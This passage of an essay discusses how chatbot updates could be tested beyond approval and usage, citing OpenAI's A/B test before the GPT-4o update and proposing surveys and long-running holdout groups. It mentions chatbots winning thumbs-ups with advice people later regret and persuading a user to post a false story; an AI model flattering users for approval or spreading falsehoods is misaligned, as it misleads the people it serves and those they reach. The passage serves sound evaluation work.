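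OpenAI ran an A/B test before the GPT-4o update, but it measured only approval and usage. A few weeks later, OpenAI could have asked users of both versions about decisions they had made on the chatbot's advice, and whether they still thought the advice was good. It could also have tested their knowledge of facts that had come up in their conversations.

Even this design would miss some effects. If a chatbot persuades someone to post a false story, her friends may believe it whichever version they use, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. To measure this kind of influence, a company would have to randomise whole towns or social networks, which leaves far fewer independent comparisons.

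It would also be wrong for a company to give people a version it suspects is harmful just to measure the damage. It would be better to release a change that has passed every check but keep a small random group on the old version for several months. Facebook's long-running test of its quality controls worked in a similar way. The company could survey both groups repeatedly to learn whether people are later glad of the replies that earn a thumbs-up today, and stop rewarding thumbs-ups if they aren't.
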